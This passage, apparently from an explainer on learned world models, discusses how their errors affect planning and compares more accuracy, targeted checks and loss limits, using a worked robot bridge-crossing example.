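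The warning signals predict errors, but not whether those errors will harm the task. In Wang and colleagues' grid, a signal of this kind could correctly indicate large errors in the distractors, and the planner would still reach the goal. The signals can also miss errors when a model has learned something false from plentiful but misleading data, because the model may predict it consistently. Hansen and Wang call hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue", but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates errors due to missing data from those that arise despite adequate coverage. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and one fairly small model.

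Coverage does make it possible to bound the error in new conditions. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which deals with models of economies, bounds the error in a rare situation, such as a disaster, by a multiple of the error measured on the training data. The bound holds only if no state is more than that many times as common in the new situation as in the training data. Suppose 1% of a robot's training crossings were icy, and now every crossing is. Its average error could be up to 100 times as large as in training. If none of the training crossings were icy, the training error would set no limit on the error on ice.

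### More accuracy, targeted checks or smaller losses

A designer who doesn't know how much error a system can tolerate could try to make the model more accurate everywhere. This suits a general-purpose system best, because the designer doesn't have to list dangers or guess future tasks. But it is slow, because halving the error in an estimated probability takes about four times as many observations, and few observations from ordinary use concern rare events. A designer can also gain a lot of accuracy without helping the planner, as Hansen and Wang's random recordings show.

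Targeted checks use the same effort where it is more likely to matter. When Zhu and colleagues gave simulated agents equal numbers of real trials, agents that tested whatever their next decisions depended on made 4 harmful changes to their behaviour, compared with 10 for those that spread their trials evenly and 44 for those that accepted changes without testing them. Targeting did not work best in every setting they tried. In physics simulation, *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes a fast learned model that also predicts where it is likely to be wrong. Deferring some of the worst cases instead of using the model for them roughly halved the remaining error. All such checks are limited to the dangers that a person or a signal has flagged.

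A designer can also limit the harm a mistake does. Suppose a safety line on the bridge takes 0.03 points off each trip and reduces the loss from a fall from 20 points to 2. With a true risk of 0.01, the bridge is now worth 0.90 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.85, more than the tunnel's 0.80. The risk in the robot's model is still 0.002, but this error is now harmless because the bridge, which the robot still takes, is the right choice. The break-even risk has also risen from 0.005 to 0.035, so the designer needs only 85 crossings without a fall to show that the bridge is the better route, and a fall during the test no longer destroys the robot.

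The safety line works even if the designer doesn't know why the robot might fall or what its world model gets wrong. Limits on losses are therefore the most useful response to errors that nobody has found. They aren't always available, because some losses can't be reduced and some limits have drawbacks that outweigh the risk they remove. A limit also has to work independently of the model. If the robot clips itself to the line only when its world model predicts a gust, it will be unprotected from a fall caused by a gust the model didn't predict.
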